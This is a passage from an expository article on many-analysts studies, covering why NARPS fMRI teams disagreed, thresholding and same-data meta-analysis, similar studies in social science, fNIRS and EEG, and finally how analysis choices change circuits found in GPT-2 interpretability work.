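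Team members greatly overestimated how many other teams would find the effects, but they were very good at ranking the hypotheses. The rank correlation between their market prices and the actual shares of teams reporting each effect was 0.962, against 0.553 for outsiders. They probably did better because they had analyzed the data and mostly bet in line with their own team's answers.

For the first four days, the organisers mistakenly described hypotheses 7 and 8 on the trading screen as being about negative effects of losses, when they were about positive ones. This may have raised the prices for those two hypotheses, but outsiders were nearly as far off on hypothesis 9, which was labelled correctly.

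The larger weakness is that each market produced only nine prices. A rank correlation across nine pairs has to reach roughly 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the outsiders' 0.553, though not significant, does not show that they had no idea which hypotheses would do well. Nine prices are also too few to tell whether team members overestimated less than outsiders did (p = 0.301). The evidence that both groups overestimated is stronger (p = 0.004 for team members and 0.008 for outsiders), but the test treats the nine hypotheses as independent, and several of them share the same scans and even the same statistical maps.

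## Why teams with the same scans gave different answers

To check which analysis settings were associated with a yes answer, the NARPS organisers coded the teams' reports of their methods by hand. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* describes the regression model they fitted, which predicted the answers of 64 teams from the hypothesis and five features of the analysis. Teams chose their own software package and smoothing width, so those that shared one setting may also have shared other practices.

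### Settings that went with a yes

| Factor | Improvement in prediction (pseudo-R²) | p-value | Resampling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 0.35 | < 0.001 | |
| Estimated smoothness of the map | 0.04 | < 0.001 | confirmed |
| Software package | 0.04 | 0.004 | inconsistent |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | 0.02 | 0.024 | inconsistent |
| Organisers' preprocessed data or own | 0.01 | 0.132 | |
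| Modelling of head motion | 0.00 | 0.281 | |

The hypothesis being tested was by far the best predictor of a team's answer. None of the five analysis features improved the prediction by more than 0.04, so together they probably explain only a small part of why teams disagreed about the same hypothesis.

The organisers supplied both the raw scans and a version preprocessed with fMRIPrep, which 48% of these teams used. The choice between them made no detectable difference to the teams' answers. Preprocessing includes many separate steps, though, and too few teams chose each option for the organisers to test every step.

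The clearest result was that the estimated smoothness of a team's finished map predicted its answers. Smoothness here means how closely neighbouring voxels resemble each other. It is expressed as a width, and averaged 9.69 mm (range 2.50 to 21.28 mm). The width of the smoothing kernel that teams applied (median 5 mm, range 0 to 9 mm), the setting papers usually report, did not significantly predict their answers. The two widths are correlated (0.71), but other steps also affect the final smoothness. For instance, teams that modelled head motion had less smooth maps.

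A smoother map can make a yes answer more likely in two ways. Averaging each voxel with its neighbours reduces noise, which raises the test statistic wherever the true effect is spread over several voxels. Many correction methods also treat a smooth map as fewer independent tests, so they set a lower cut-off. The regression can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In their models, 73% of the teams included estimates of head motion, but this had no detectable effect on their answers. Other modelling choices were too varied to test. For example, 44 teams ignored how long participants took to respond, and the others accounted for it in several different ways.

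The most popular software packages were SPM (23 teams), FSL (21) and AFNI (7). The odds of a team answering yes were 6.69 times as high with FSL as with SPM. For example, if an SPM team had a 20% chance of answering yes to a hypothesis (odds of 1 to 4), an FSL team would have a 63% chance. Teams also answered yes more often with parametric correction, which assumes a mathematical form for the noise, than with nonparametric correction, which typically estimates the noise by reshuffling the data.

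Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues checked these results with a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew a new set of teams at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the model each time. The effect of smoothness held up, but support for the effects of software and correction method was inconsistent. Only 14 teams used nonparametric correction, and some of the random draws left out one of the options. The evidence for the odds ratio of 6.69 is therefore weak, even though the effect is large.

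The last step was to decide whether an active voxel lay inside the region named in the hypothesis. Anatomists do not agree on the boundary of the vmPFC, so some teams used a brain atlas, some used a map compiled from earlier studies and some judged by eye. In the supplement, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that two teams with identical thresholded maps could have reached opposite answers at this step, but they could not test this either because the teams used too many different methods.

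### Similar maps on either side of a cut-off

The active voxels in the teams' thresholded maps overlapped very little. Two maps typically agreed on at least 93% of voxels, but mostly because both left the same voxels blank. Among voxels active in at least one of the two maps, the median share active in both was between 0.00 and 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. This share is called the Jaccard index.

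Differences in map size explain part of this low overlap. On hypothesis 1, the median team had 1,940 active voxels and the highest count was 118,181. Even if a map of the median size lay entirely inside the largest one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.016. On hypothesis 9, 29 of the 65 thresholded maps had no active voxels. In just over half of all pairs, one map was empty and the other was not, so the median overlap had to be zero regardless of where the other teams found activity.

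The unthresholded maps were much more alike. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 across the hypotheses. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues sorted the maps for each hypothesis into three clusters by similarity, and the average correlation within the largest cluster was between 0.44 and 0.85.

Similar maps can give opposite answers. Suppose a region has five voxels, and team A finds z-values (standardised test statistics) of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.3. Team B's pipeline leaves a little more noise in the data, which makes each value a tenth lower: 0.9, 1.35, 1.8, 2.25 and 2.97. The correlation between the two maps is exactly 1, but they have no overlap after a cut-off of 3.1 is applied. Team A has one active voxel and answers yes, while team B has none and answers no.

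Readers can check how often this happened using the published share of yes answers in each cluster. The table omits hypotheses 3 and 4 because they use the same maps as 1 and 2.

| Hypothesis | Average correlation, all pairs | Teams in main cluster | Average correlation, main cluster | Yes answers in main cluster | Yes answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 50 | 0.67 | 19 of 50 | 3 of 14 |
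| 2 | 0.52 | 43 | 0.74 | 8 of 43 | 6 of 21 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 41 | 0.78 | 39 of 41 | 15 of 23 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 47 | 0.44 | 8 of 47 | 13 of 17 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 31 | 0.85 | 0 of 31 | 3 of 33 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 36 | 0.59 | 0 of 36 | 3 of 28 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 47 | 0.56 | 2 of 47 | 0 of 17 |

(The paper's text gives the lowest average correlation as 0.18, but its own table has 0.21.)

Hypothesis 1 fits the example well. The main cluster split 19 to 31, and both teams were in that cluster in 64% of the pairs that contradicted each other. On hypothesis 6, by contrast, the answer depended heavily on what kind of map a team had produced. Only 8 of the 47 teams in the main cluster answered yes, compared with 13 of the 17 teams outside it. Both teams were in the main cluster in only 35% of the contradictory pairs on hypothesis 6, and in 14% on hypothesis 5.

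### Seven maps with the sign reversed

On hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams produced maps that correlated negatively with those of the main cluster. Four of the seven used a misspecified model.

To find the effect of gains, an analyst has to separate the brain's response to seeing any gamble from the way this response changes with the size of the gain. The four teams' models did not separate them properly. Brain regions that respond to value tend to become less active while people do a task, so a model that mixes the two can make activity appear to fall as gains increase when it actually rises.

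Suppose a voxel's response to a gamble is −5 + 0.1 × gain. The gains in this group ran from 10 to 40 in steps of 2, so the response rises from −4 to −1 but stays negative. A regression with a separate term for the gamble itself recovers the correct slope of 0.1. Without that term, the regression has to fit negative responses with a variable that is always positive, so it gives a slope of about −0.08. The seven teams' average map supports this kind of explanation, since it correlated at 0.87 with the map of overall activity during the task.

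Two more of the seven teams included several regressors correlated with the gain, so their coefficient for gains reflected only the signal that the other regressors did not explain. This is a different quantity from the one in the hypothesis. The seventh team gave no modelling details.

These were errors or changes of question, not defensible alternatives, but they caused little of the disagreement in the yes-or-no answers. On hypothesis 1, 34% of the 64 teams answered yes, and the share would be 35% without the seven teams.

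### The same threshold for every team

If teams with similar maps disagreed because they had chosen different cut-offs and drawn the regions differently, a common rule should make them agree. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested this by applying one definition of each region to the teams' unthresholded maps and counting a team as a yes if any activity in the region passed the cut-off. They used two cut-offs in turn, first p < 0.001 for clusters of more than ten voxels, then a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%, which limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. The shares below come from the supplement, and the two averages at the bottom are calculated from them.

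| Hypothesis | Teams' own answers | Common cut-off, p < 0.001 | Common cut-off, FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 39.1% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 22.9% | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 84.3% | 90.6% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 32.9% | 56.2% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 17.2% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 5.7% | 4.7% | 9.4% |
| Average distance from consensus | 20% | 19% | 25% |
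| Average pairwise disagreement rate | 30% | 27% | 35% |

The first rule barely reduced the disagreement, and the second, FDR, increased it. FDR sets the cut-off from each map's own p-values, so a map with large statistics throughout gets a more lenient cut-off, which may have widened the gaps between teams. Neither rule is ideal, and the first is known to let through too many false positives. The organisers lacked the information to apply the most common kind of correction.

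Still, the result shows that different cut-offs can't fully explain the disagreement. Teams A and B in the example above used the same cut-off but disagreed because their statistics differed slightly in size, which correlation does not measure. Much of the disagreement in NARPS must have arisen in the same way, before anybody applied a cut-off.

The choice of rule also changed the majority answer. Most teams answered no to hypothesis 2, and the first rule also gave a no for most maps, but the second gave a yes for 77% of them. For hypothesis 6, the majority was yes under the first rule and no under the second.

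### Whether the teams really disagreed

Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the NARPS maps and concluded that the teams mostly showed "a varied strength of agreement rather than disagreement". They blame the apparent disagreement on the habit of hiding everything below the threshold, and recommend highlighting the strongest results while still showing the rest.

The accompanying poster by Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them*, shows that the teams' thresholded maps for hypotheses 1 and 3 overlap little, while most of the unthresholded maps correlate highly. A few maps differ from the rest, and a few have inverted signs. *Go Figure* (2025) argues that the impression of high variability comes primarily from thresholding the maps before comparing them. Thomas Nichols, who co-wrote *Go Figure*, was also a lead author of the NARPS paper.

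*Go Figure* also tested how much results vary when the pipeline stays the same. It analyzed 47 participants' scans for hypothesis 2, then repeated the analysis with fewer and fewer participants. Removing one person reduced the number of active clusters by 25% in one case and raised it by 18% in another, while the unthresholded maps barely changed. Thresholded maps are evidently so unstable that low overlap between two of them is poor evidence of a serious disagreement.

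In the opinion piece *The Failure of Blobology*, Hanson (2022) likewise blames the yes-or-no format for some of the divergence, and notes that teams agreed with the majority 80% of the time. He also mistakenly calculates that the pattern of answers was about 700 times less likely than chance. He multiplies the nine shares of yes answers, which gives the probability that a team would say yes to all nine hypotheses, and hardly any team would do that. If the answers were independent, the probability that a team would give the majority's answer to all nine would be about 12%, about 60 times the chance level.

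Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured how much the teams' z-values varied at each voxel, and found that the variance was often several times what they would expect between entirely different datasets. This is compatible with the high correlations, because a correlation compares patterns and ignores the overall size of the values. If one team's z-values are twice as large as another's everywhere, the correlation is perfect but the variance can still be large.

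Both descriptions of the data can therefore be accurate, but Taylor and colleagues' interpretation is only partly convincing. It fits hypothesis 1 well, since most contradictions there arose between teams with similar maps. Hypothesis 6 supports it less, because the average correlation was only 0.44 even within the main cluster, and teams with different kinds of maps tended to give different answers.

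High correlations between the teams' maps also partly reflect shared noise, because all the teams analyzed the same scans. The maps would resemble each other even if the brain did not respond to gains or losses at all. A correlation across the whole brain is a poor measure of how closely the maps agree in a small region such as the amygdala.

Differences in strength matter here because a z-value measures the strength of the evidence, and the teams had to say whether the evidence was strong enough. If one team finds a z-value of 1.5 and another finds 4 at the same voxel, they agree on the direction of the effect, but the first has found almost nothing and the second has a clear result. A reader could see from the full map how close the first team came to the threshold, but not which team's z-value to believe.

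Part of the large variance between teams for hypotheses 1 and 3 comes from maps with reversed signs. The variance is also in test statistics, which can be small because the estimated effect is small or because the estimate is noisy. The developers of AFNI point out that the teams uploaded maps of their statistics but not of their estimated effects. For most teams, the shared maps therefore don't show whether they disagreed about how strongly the brain responded or only about how certain they were.

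### Pooling maps that come from the same data

The organisers also combined the teams' unthresholded maps into one map per hypothesis. The combined maps showed significant activity somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except the ninth. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite this as evidence that pooling can give a consistent result even when individual teams' results are inconsistent, and that fMRI can give reliable answers.

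Inside the regions named in the hypotheses, the pooled maps supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. The evidence was strong for hypothesis 5, with 2,101 of the region's 3,402 voxels significant, but much weaker for the other three: 7 of 3,402 voxels for hypothesis 2, 7 of 173 for hypothesis 4 and 39 of 3,402 for hypothesis 6. Most teams had answered no to all three. More teams supported hypothesis 1 than any other hypothesis except the fifth, yet the pooled map had no significant voxels in its region. The seven reversed maps may have contributed to this by lowering the average.

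Pooling results from the same data requires care, because standard methods assume that each result comes from separate data. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, worked out how to adapt them. They started from Stouffer's method, which takes the average of K z-values at a voxel and multiplies it by √K:

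Z = √K · (average z)

The formula makes sense for independent studies. If four studies each find a z-value of 1.5, their combined evidence is stronger than any one study's, and the formula gives 3. But if four teams get 1.5 from the same scans with nearly the same pipeline, they have nearly repeated one analysis, so the combined z-value should stay close to 1.5.

The correction is to divide the average by its actual standard deviation, which depends on how correlated the pipelines are. If r is the average correlation between two different pipelines, then

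Z = (average z) / √((1 + (K − 1)r) / K)

With r = 0 this is Stouffer's original formula, and with r = 1 it is the average. For 20 pipelines with a correlation of 0.8, the original formula spreads the z-values about four times too widely, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would find an effect in about 34% of voxels that have none. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues simulated data with no true effect and confirmed that the original method produced far too many false positives, while the corrected one kept them at the intended rate.

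They also tried generalized least squares (GLS), a more sophisticated method that gives less weight to pipelines that largely duplicate each other. If half of the maps came from one pipeline run on different computers, GLS would give that whole group little more weight than a single map. In theory this is the best way to combine correlated results, and it also passed the simulations.

The methods gave very different results on real maps from 55 NARPS teams for hypothesis 1. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, the corrected Stouffer method found activity in 9% of voxels. Two variants, designed to stop pooling from exaggerating the evidence, found it in 11% and 14%. The two versions of GLS found it in 48% and 60%. Most of the voxels that were significant under GLS came from the teams whose maps were the reverse of the majority's. GLS gives more weight to maps that differ from the rest, and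 in NARPS these included maps from misspecified models.

On a second dataset, for which one laboratory had run 24 similar pipelines, all five methods agreed closely and found activity in 28% to 31% of voxels. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected Stouffer method as the default and GLS only for fairly uniform sets of pipelines. All of their methods assume that every pipeline suits the question, so researchers have to check the models before pooling the maps.

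## Other many-analysts studies and the objections to the method

NARPS used data from a single gambling experiment, so its numbers might not hold for other data. Other researchers have measured the effect of analysis choices in brain imaging and the social sciences, and their studies have drawn objections, some of which apply more to NARPS than others.

### One experiment and 6,912 pipelines

Eight years before NARPS, Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, ran a large multiverse analysis of a single fMRI experiment. He had counted 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps in an earlier survey of 241 published fMRI studies, and he wanted to know how much such differences could change a result. He used scans of 13 people who had to make a movement on some trials and hold it back on others, and compared their brain activity on the two kinds of trial.

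Carp picked ten steps at which published studies differ and gave each one two to four options. They included three smoothing kernels (4, 8 and 12 mm) and four ways of handling head motion. The number of combinations was

2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 6,912

He then applied five methods of correcting for multiple comparisons to each resulting map, which gave 34,560 thresholded maps.

For each voxel, Carp took the difference between the highest and lowest z-values that any pipeline produced. The median difference was 3.44, enough to move a voxel from zero to past a common cut-off of 3.1. The differences were largest where average activity was strongest. The location of the strongest activity also varied. Many pipelines put it in the same few regions, but across all pipelines it fell in 672 different places in the left hemisphere and 534 in the right.

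These figures describe extremes, so they don't measure how far apart two ordinary analyses would be. The gap between the highest and lowest of 6,912 values can only grow as an analyst adds pipelines. Part of the gap may also arise because the pipelines don't all test the same thing. Two of Carp's three models of the brain's response test how strong the response is, and the third tests whether it unfolds differently over time.

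Because Carp could change one setting at a time, he could also see where in the brain each one mattered. The smoothing kernel and the model of the response mattered most in the regions with the strongest activity, while the handling of head motion mattered most near the edges of the brain. A setting that has little effect on the test of a hypothesis about one region can therefore determine the result for another region.

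### Red cards and immigration

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,034 professional footballers and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Two raters had scored each player's skin tone from photographs. The teams' odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin, ranged from 0.9 to 2.9, with a median of 1.31. If very light-skinned players were sent off in 4 of every 1,000 games, the median estimate would mean about 5 for very dark-skinned players, and the highest would mean almost 12.

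Most teams' estimates were close to the median, but some teams found no association. The standard errors also varied a lot across teams, so teams with similar odds ratios could still disagree about whether the result was significant. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on a single team's analysis.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to trace such differences to their causes. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, with six questions about what the government should provide, and two measures of immigration, the share of immigrants in the population and its yearly change. Each team submitted its plan before running its models.

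The 71 teams with numerical results ran 1,253 models. A little more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which brought the number of conclusions to 89:

- 54 rejected the hypothesis (60.7%).
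- 23 supported it (25.8%).
- 12 held that these data could not test it (13.5%).

The paper gives 28.5% for the 23 supporting conclusions, apparently with two digits swapped, and two of its authors repeat the figure in a later reply. Among the 77 conclusions with a verdict, the pairwise disagreement rate is 42%, compared with an average of 30% in NARPS.

Breznau and colleagues then read all the models and listed 166 decisions that distinguished them. They tried to predict the results from the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, together with measures of the researchers' expertise and beliefs. This left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained. They infer that there is a "hidden universe" of small decisions that vary from one researcher to another.

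The 95.2% figure mostly reflects differences among models from the same team. Teams ran 17.5 models each on average, and only 11.2% of the total variance was between teams. Of that between-team variance, 82.4% remained unexplained.

A simple regression can also miss variance that comes from decisions acting in combination. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models by combining a fixed list of decisions, and 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance in the results. Only the analysis should have differed between these models, so the rest of the variance presumably came from such combinations. Some of the "hidden universe" may therefore consist of known decisions whose effects depend on each other.

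The teams' conclusions did not follow closely from their numerical results either. The share of a team's own results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so two teams with the same estimates could still have interpreted them differently.

### Agreement in other kinds of brain recording

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood oxygen by shining light into the head. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI, but hair and skin affect the signal, and the field has no standard way of analyzing it. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) gave 38 teams two datasets, one from people listening to speech and noise and one from people tapping their fingers.

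The seven hypotheses about the first dataset concerned group averages, and nearly 80% of teams agreed on them. Agreement was highest on hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported, for instance that speech activates the left auditory cortex. This may be because those effects are large enough for almost any pipeline to find. But the teams also knew which answer to expect, and analysts tend to recheck their pipeline when a result surprises them.

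The hypotheses about finger tapping concerned individual participants, so teams could not reduce noise by averaging across a group. Teams agreed less on these hypotheses, though agreement improved with the quality of a person's data. Disagreement came mainly from how teams handled poor-quality data, how they modeled the response and which statistical tests they used. Teams that were more confident in their analysis also agreed more with each other, and confidence was correlated with years of experience. Agreement among experienced researchers could mean that they make fewer mistakes, or that they learned the same habits.

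EEGManyPipelines is a similar project on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its main results appeared in a 2026 preprint, *Many Pipelines, One Dataset*, and its publication list shows no journal version yet. The figures here come from the project's final report to its funder, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, titled *EEGManyPipelines*. 168 teams tested eight hypotheses on recordings from 33 people doing a memory task, and no two pipelines were identical. On the hypotheses about the brain's average response to an event, consensus was 76.9%, although effect sizes differed notably between teams. The choice of reference electrode and the cut-off of the filter that removes slow drifts predicted effect size.

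The 80% and 76.9% are similar to the figure in NARPS, where 80% of answers matched the majority. But such figures cannot fall below 50%, and they depend on how many easy hypotheses the organisers include.

### Whether organisers pick hard cases

Researchers who want to show that analysis choices matter have a reason to pick a question where those choices will probably change the result. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, dealt with this by drawing 100 studies from a stratified random sample of published work. At least five analysts independently reanalyzed one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

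Of these, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Agreement on the size of the effect was much lower. Only 34% of the estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20.

Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each of five analysts had agreed with a probability of 74%, independently of the claim, this would have happened for about 22 claims. The disagreement was thus somewhat concentrated in certain studies, as one would expect if some claims are more robust than others. Conclusions from experiments held up more often than those from observational data, where the analyst has more variables to choose from.

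The sample leaves out studies with unavailable data, results that failed a first reproduction check, or claims too ambiguous to match to a single test. The analysts could also read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods. Both the exclusions and the access to the paper probably raised agreement, so it is hard to dismiss the earlier many-analysts studies as a few unlucky cases. NARPS was also selective, because its organisers chose a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed, so its 20% average distance from consensus should not serve as an estimate for fMRI research in general.

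### Whether the teams answered the same question

The objection that does most damage to the red-card study is that its question was vague. Two sociologists in Munich read the teams' reports and found at least four versions of it:

- Do dark-skinned players get more red cards? This calls for a simple comparison with no adjustments.
- Do referees treat dark-skinned players differently because of their skin tone? Here the analyst has to compare players who are otherwise alike, for example in their position on the field.
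- Which variables predict red cards best, and is skin tone one of them?
- What might an unusual method turn up? Some teams tried one on purpose, because they knew that many others were working on the same data.

An adjustment that makes sense for one version of the research question can make the answer to another less accurate. The number of goals a player scores may help to predict red cards, but a player who is sent off misses the rest of that game and at least the next one, which leaves less time to score. Adjusting for goals therefore distorts an estimate of the referee's bias.

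The sociologists chose the version of the question about referees' bias and ran 486 models, varying the adjustments for age, height, weight, position, club or country, and games won. Every model gave an odds ratio above 1. The median was 1.28, close to the original teams' median, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. They concluded that analyses of a precise question give consistent answers.

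That comparison overstates the gain, because two teams with odds ratios of 2.88 and 2.93 account for most of the standard deviation of 0.45. Without them it would be roughly 0.2. The 486 models also share one type of regression and data prepared by the same two authors, while real teams would differ in both. A fairer comparison is with the ten original teams that had clearly asked about bias, whose standard deviation was 0.10. The precise question does seem to have helped, though ten teams is a small sample.

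It did much less for yes-or-no answers. Only 68% of the 486 models gave statistically significant results. If significance had decided the conclusion, two models drawn at random would have contradicted each other 44% of the time, despite nearly identical odds ratios. The same thing happened in NARPS when teams with similar maps fell on different sides of a cut-off.

Consistent results can still be wrong. The data did not record each player's minutes on the field. The sociologists calculated that a missing factor with fairly weak links to skin tone and red cards would be enough to make the result non-significant. They think such a factor probably exists, in which case all 486 models would be wrong.

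Engzell made a similar criticism of the immigration study in a letter to the journal. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, accepted much of it and agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses and measurements more carefully. In their defence, they say they meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a given hypothesis and data that might be suitable for testing it. They add that the variation remained after they adjusted for which measures a team had used, and that nobody yet has evidence of how much a sharper hypothesis would reduce it.

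The hypothesis was clearly open to more than one reading, since 16 teams each reached two conclusions. But the reply is partly reasonable, because published papers often test hypotheses that are just as loose. Breznau and colleagues showed how much answers vary under such conditions, but their study cannot show how much of that variation would remain if everyone agreed on the quantity to estimate.

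Analysts can also disagree about a question that seems precise. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported on an event where teams analyzed the same recordings of nerve cells. The question about sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of activity, was supposed to be the most concrete, but the teams' answers varied widely. They disagreed even more on two other questions.

This objection applies much less to NARPS, because each hypothesis specified a region, an effect and a group of participants. Analysts could still interpret some details differently, such as where the vmPFC ends. But using the organisers' common definition of each region and a common cut-off hardly reduced the disagreement, so vague wording can explain only a small part of it.

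### Wrong and weak analyses

Some of the variation in any many-analysts study comes from mistakes. Breznau and colleagues reran every team's code and found that some results did not reproduce, either because of coding mistakes or because the code did not match the model the team had intended. Those teams could then correct their results. The study reports the variation that remained after this check, so simple mistakes are less likely to explain it.

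A model can also be a poor way to answer the question even when it runs as intended. To check for this, Breznau and colleagues had participants rank other teams' models by quality. Neither methodological expertise nor knowledge of the topic was significantly associated with the results. Aczel and colleagues asked outside evaluators to rate a subset of their reanalyses and also found no sign that poor statistics caused the disagreement. Conclusions held up somewhat more often among analyses rated medium than among those rated high, though this may be noise.

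This evidence is weaker than it looks because the participants in the immigration study ranked models from rough descriptions, which would not reveal a mistake in the code or data preparation. Raters from the same field may also share its bad habits. The ratings still show that a reader could not have picked out the deviating results by asking other experts which analyses looked sound.

In NARPS, the objection applies to particular teams, such as the four with a misspecified model, but their maps had little effect on the share of yes answers. But the organisers did not rerun every team's pipeline, so other errors may have gone unnoticed.

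Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, avoided differences between teams by running 24 pipelines themselves on scans of 1,080 people. They varied the software, the smoothing kernel, the correction for head motion and the model of the response. The share of the motor cortex that was active varied slightly between pipelines, but the overall pattern was the same in all of them. They had chosen a simple task with a robust effect, in which people moved their hands, feet or tongue. The result suggests that these settings do little harm when the effect is strong, but it doesn't show what they do when the effect is weak.

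### One team, one vote

A related complaint is that counting answers gives a careless analysis the same weight as a careful one. If 26 of 70 teams say yes, this does not mean the hypothesis has a 37% chance of being true, because those 26 teams might all have made the same mistake, or the other 44 might have.

Giving each team's result equal weight is defensible if the aim is to describe what competent researchers would report, because someone reading a single paper usually can't tell which kind of team wrote it. It becomes a problem when someone treats the majority result as the correct answer. Aczel and colleagues caution against blanket rules for combining results from different analyses.

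Any other system of weights needs a standard of quality, and the obvious candidates have flaws. The EEGManyPipelines team measured how far each pipeline departed from the typical order of steps. Teams with more unusual pipelines tended to find weaker effects. This might mean that they processed the data badly, or that the usual order exaggerates the effect. The final report proposes to settle this with simulated data, in which the true effect is known.

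NARPS also counted every team's conclusions equally. The objection doesn't weaken the finding that teams disagreed, but it considerably weakens the case for using the majority's conclusions to decide what the vmPFC does.

### Volunteers with nothing at stake

Teams in these studies generally know that they will be co-authors whatever they find. Breznau and colleagues promised this to remove the pressure to produce a particular result. But a sole author may check an analysis more thoroughly than one of 161 contributors. Some red-card teams tried unusual methods because others would cover the usual ones, a choice that makes sense only when many teams analyze the same data. Aczel and colleagues also concede that some of their analysts may have wanted to find something new.

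Ordinary research has the opposite problem, since a positive result is easier to publish. Aczel and colleagues found that the original studies reported larger effects than the reanalyses, with medians of 0.43 and 0.35 standard deviations. The original researchers may have leaned towards favourable analyses, but the way the claims were selected would also tend to produce such a gap. Every claim in the sample had been statistically significant in the original paper, which favours claims whose original analysis happened to give a large estimate. Other analyses of the same data would then tend to give smaller estimates even if everyone had been honest.

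Breznau and colleagues also asked participants about their attitudes to immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis. Neither was significantly associated with their results. This counts against the idea that the volunteers found what they wanted to find, but it is weaker evidence about researchers whose funding depends on their results.

The objection applies in full to NARPS, since nobody's career depended on what the teams found about the amygdala's response to losses. It is unclear how higher stakes would have changed the amount of disagreement. They might have made teams more careful and brought their answers closer together, or pushed each team towards whichever pipeline gave a publishable result.

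## Choices that change a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers score every connection in the network, average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that pass a cut-off, much as brain researchers look for active voxels. A small difference between two analyses can therefore add a connection to the circuit or remove one, as it did with voxels in the thresholded maps in NARPS.

The most studied example is indirect object identification, in which a language model reads "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, does this. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry out attention, and sorts them into seven classes. These include name mover heads, which copy a name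 from earlier in the sentence to the output, and negative name mover heads, which push the output away from the correct answer.

### From prompts to a circuit

Researchers start by writing prompts. For this task they usually fill 15 sentence templates with different names, sometimes naming the giver first and sometimes the receiver. Other templates would be just as defensible.

Each prompt also needs a corrupted version, which resembles the original but no longer leads to the same answer. One option is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Another is to replace all the names with unrelated ones, and a third is to add random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside the model.

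The next step is to score each connection between two components, called an edge. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives one edge the activity it has on the corrupted prompt. The score is the resulting change in the output:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, Mₑ is the activity that edge e carries, and Y is a measure of the output. For this task Y is usually the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" is normally 3 higher than that of "John", but only 2.4 higher after the replacement, the edge's score is −0.6. Researchers can also run the corrupted prompt and restore the original activity.

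An exact score takes two runs of the model for each edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts would need about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore usually approximate the score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient, the rate at which Y changes with the edge's activity, by the difference between the edge's activity on the original and corrupted prompts. The gradient may change between the two prompts, so EAP-IG, a refinement from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages it over several points in between.

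The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the prompts, using the mean or sometimes the median, and chooses how many edges to keep, starting with the largest averages in absolute value. Finally, the researcher tests the circuit's faithfulness by running it while replacing the activity on all other edges.

To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index again, this time counting shared edges instead of shared voxels. For edge sets A and B,

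J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 of them score only 15/25, or 0.6, on the index, although each shares 75% of its edges with the other. The score also depends on the circuits' size, as it did for the brain maps.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran an early systematic test of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They scored whole attention heads in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the correct name as Y, they detected 6 of 13 known heads by adding noise and 6 by swapping names. At most four heads can have been detected by both methods.

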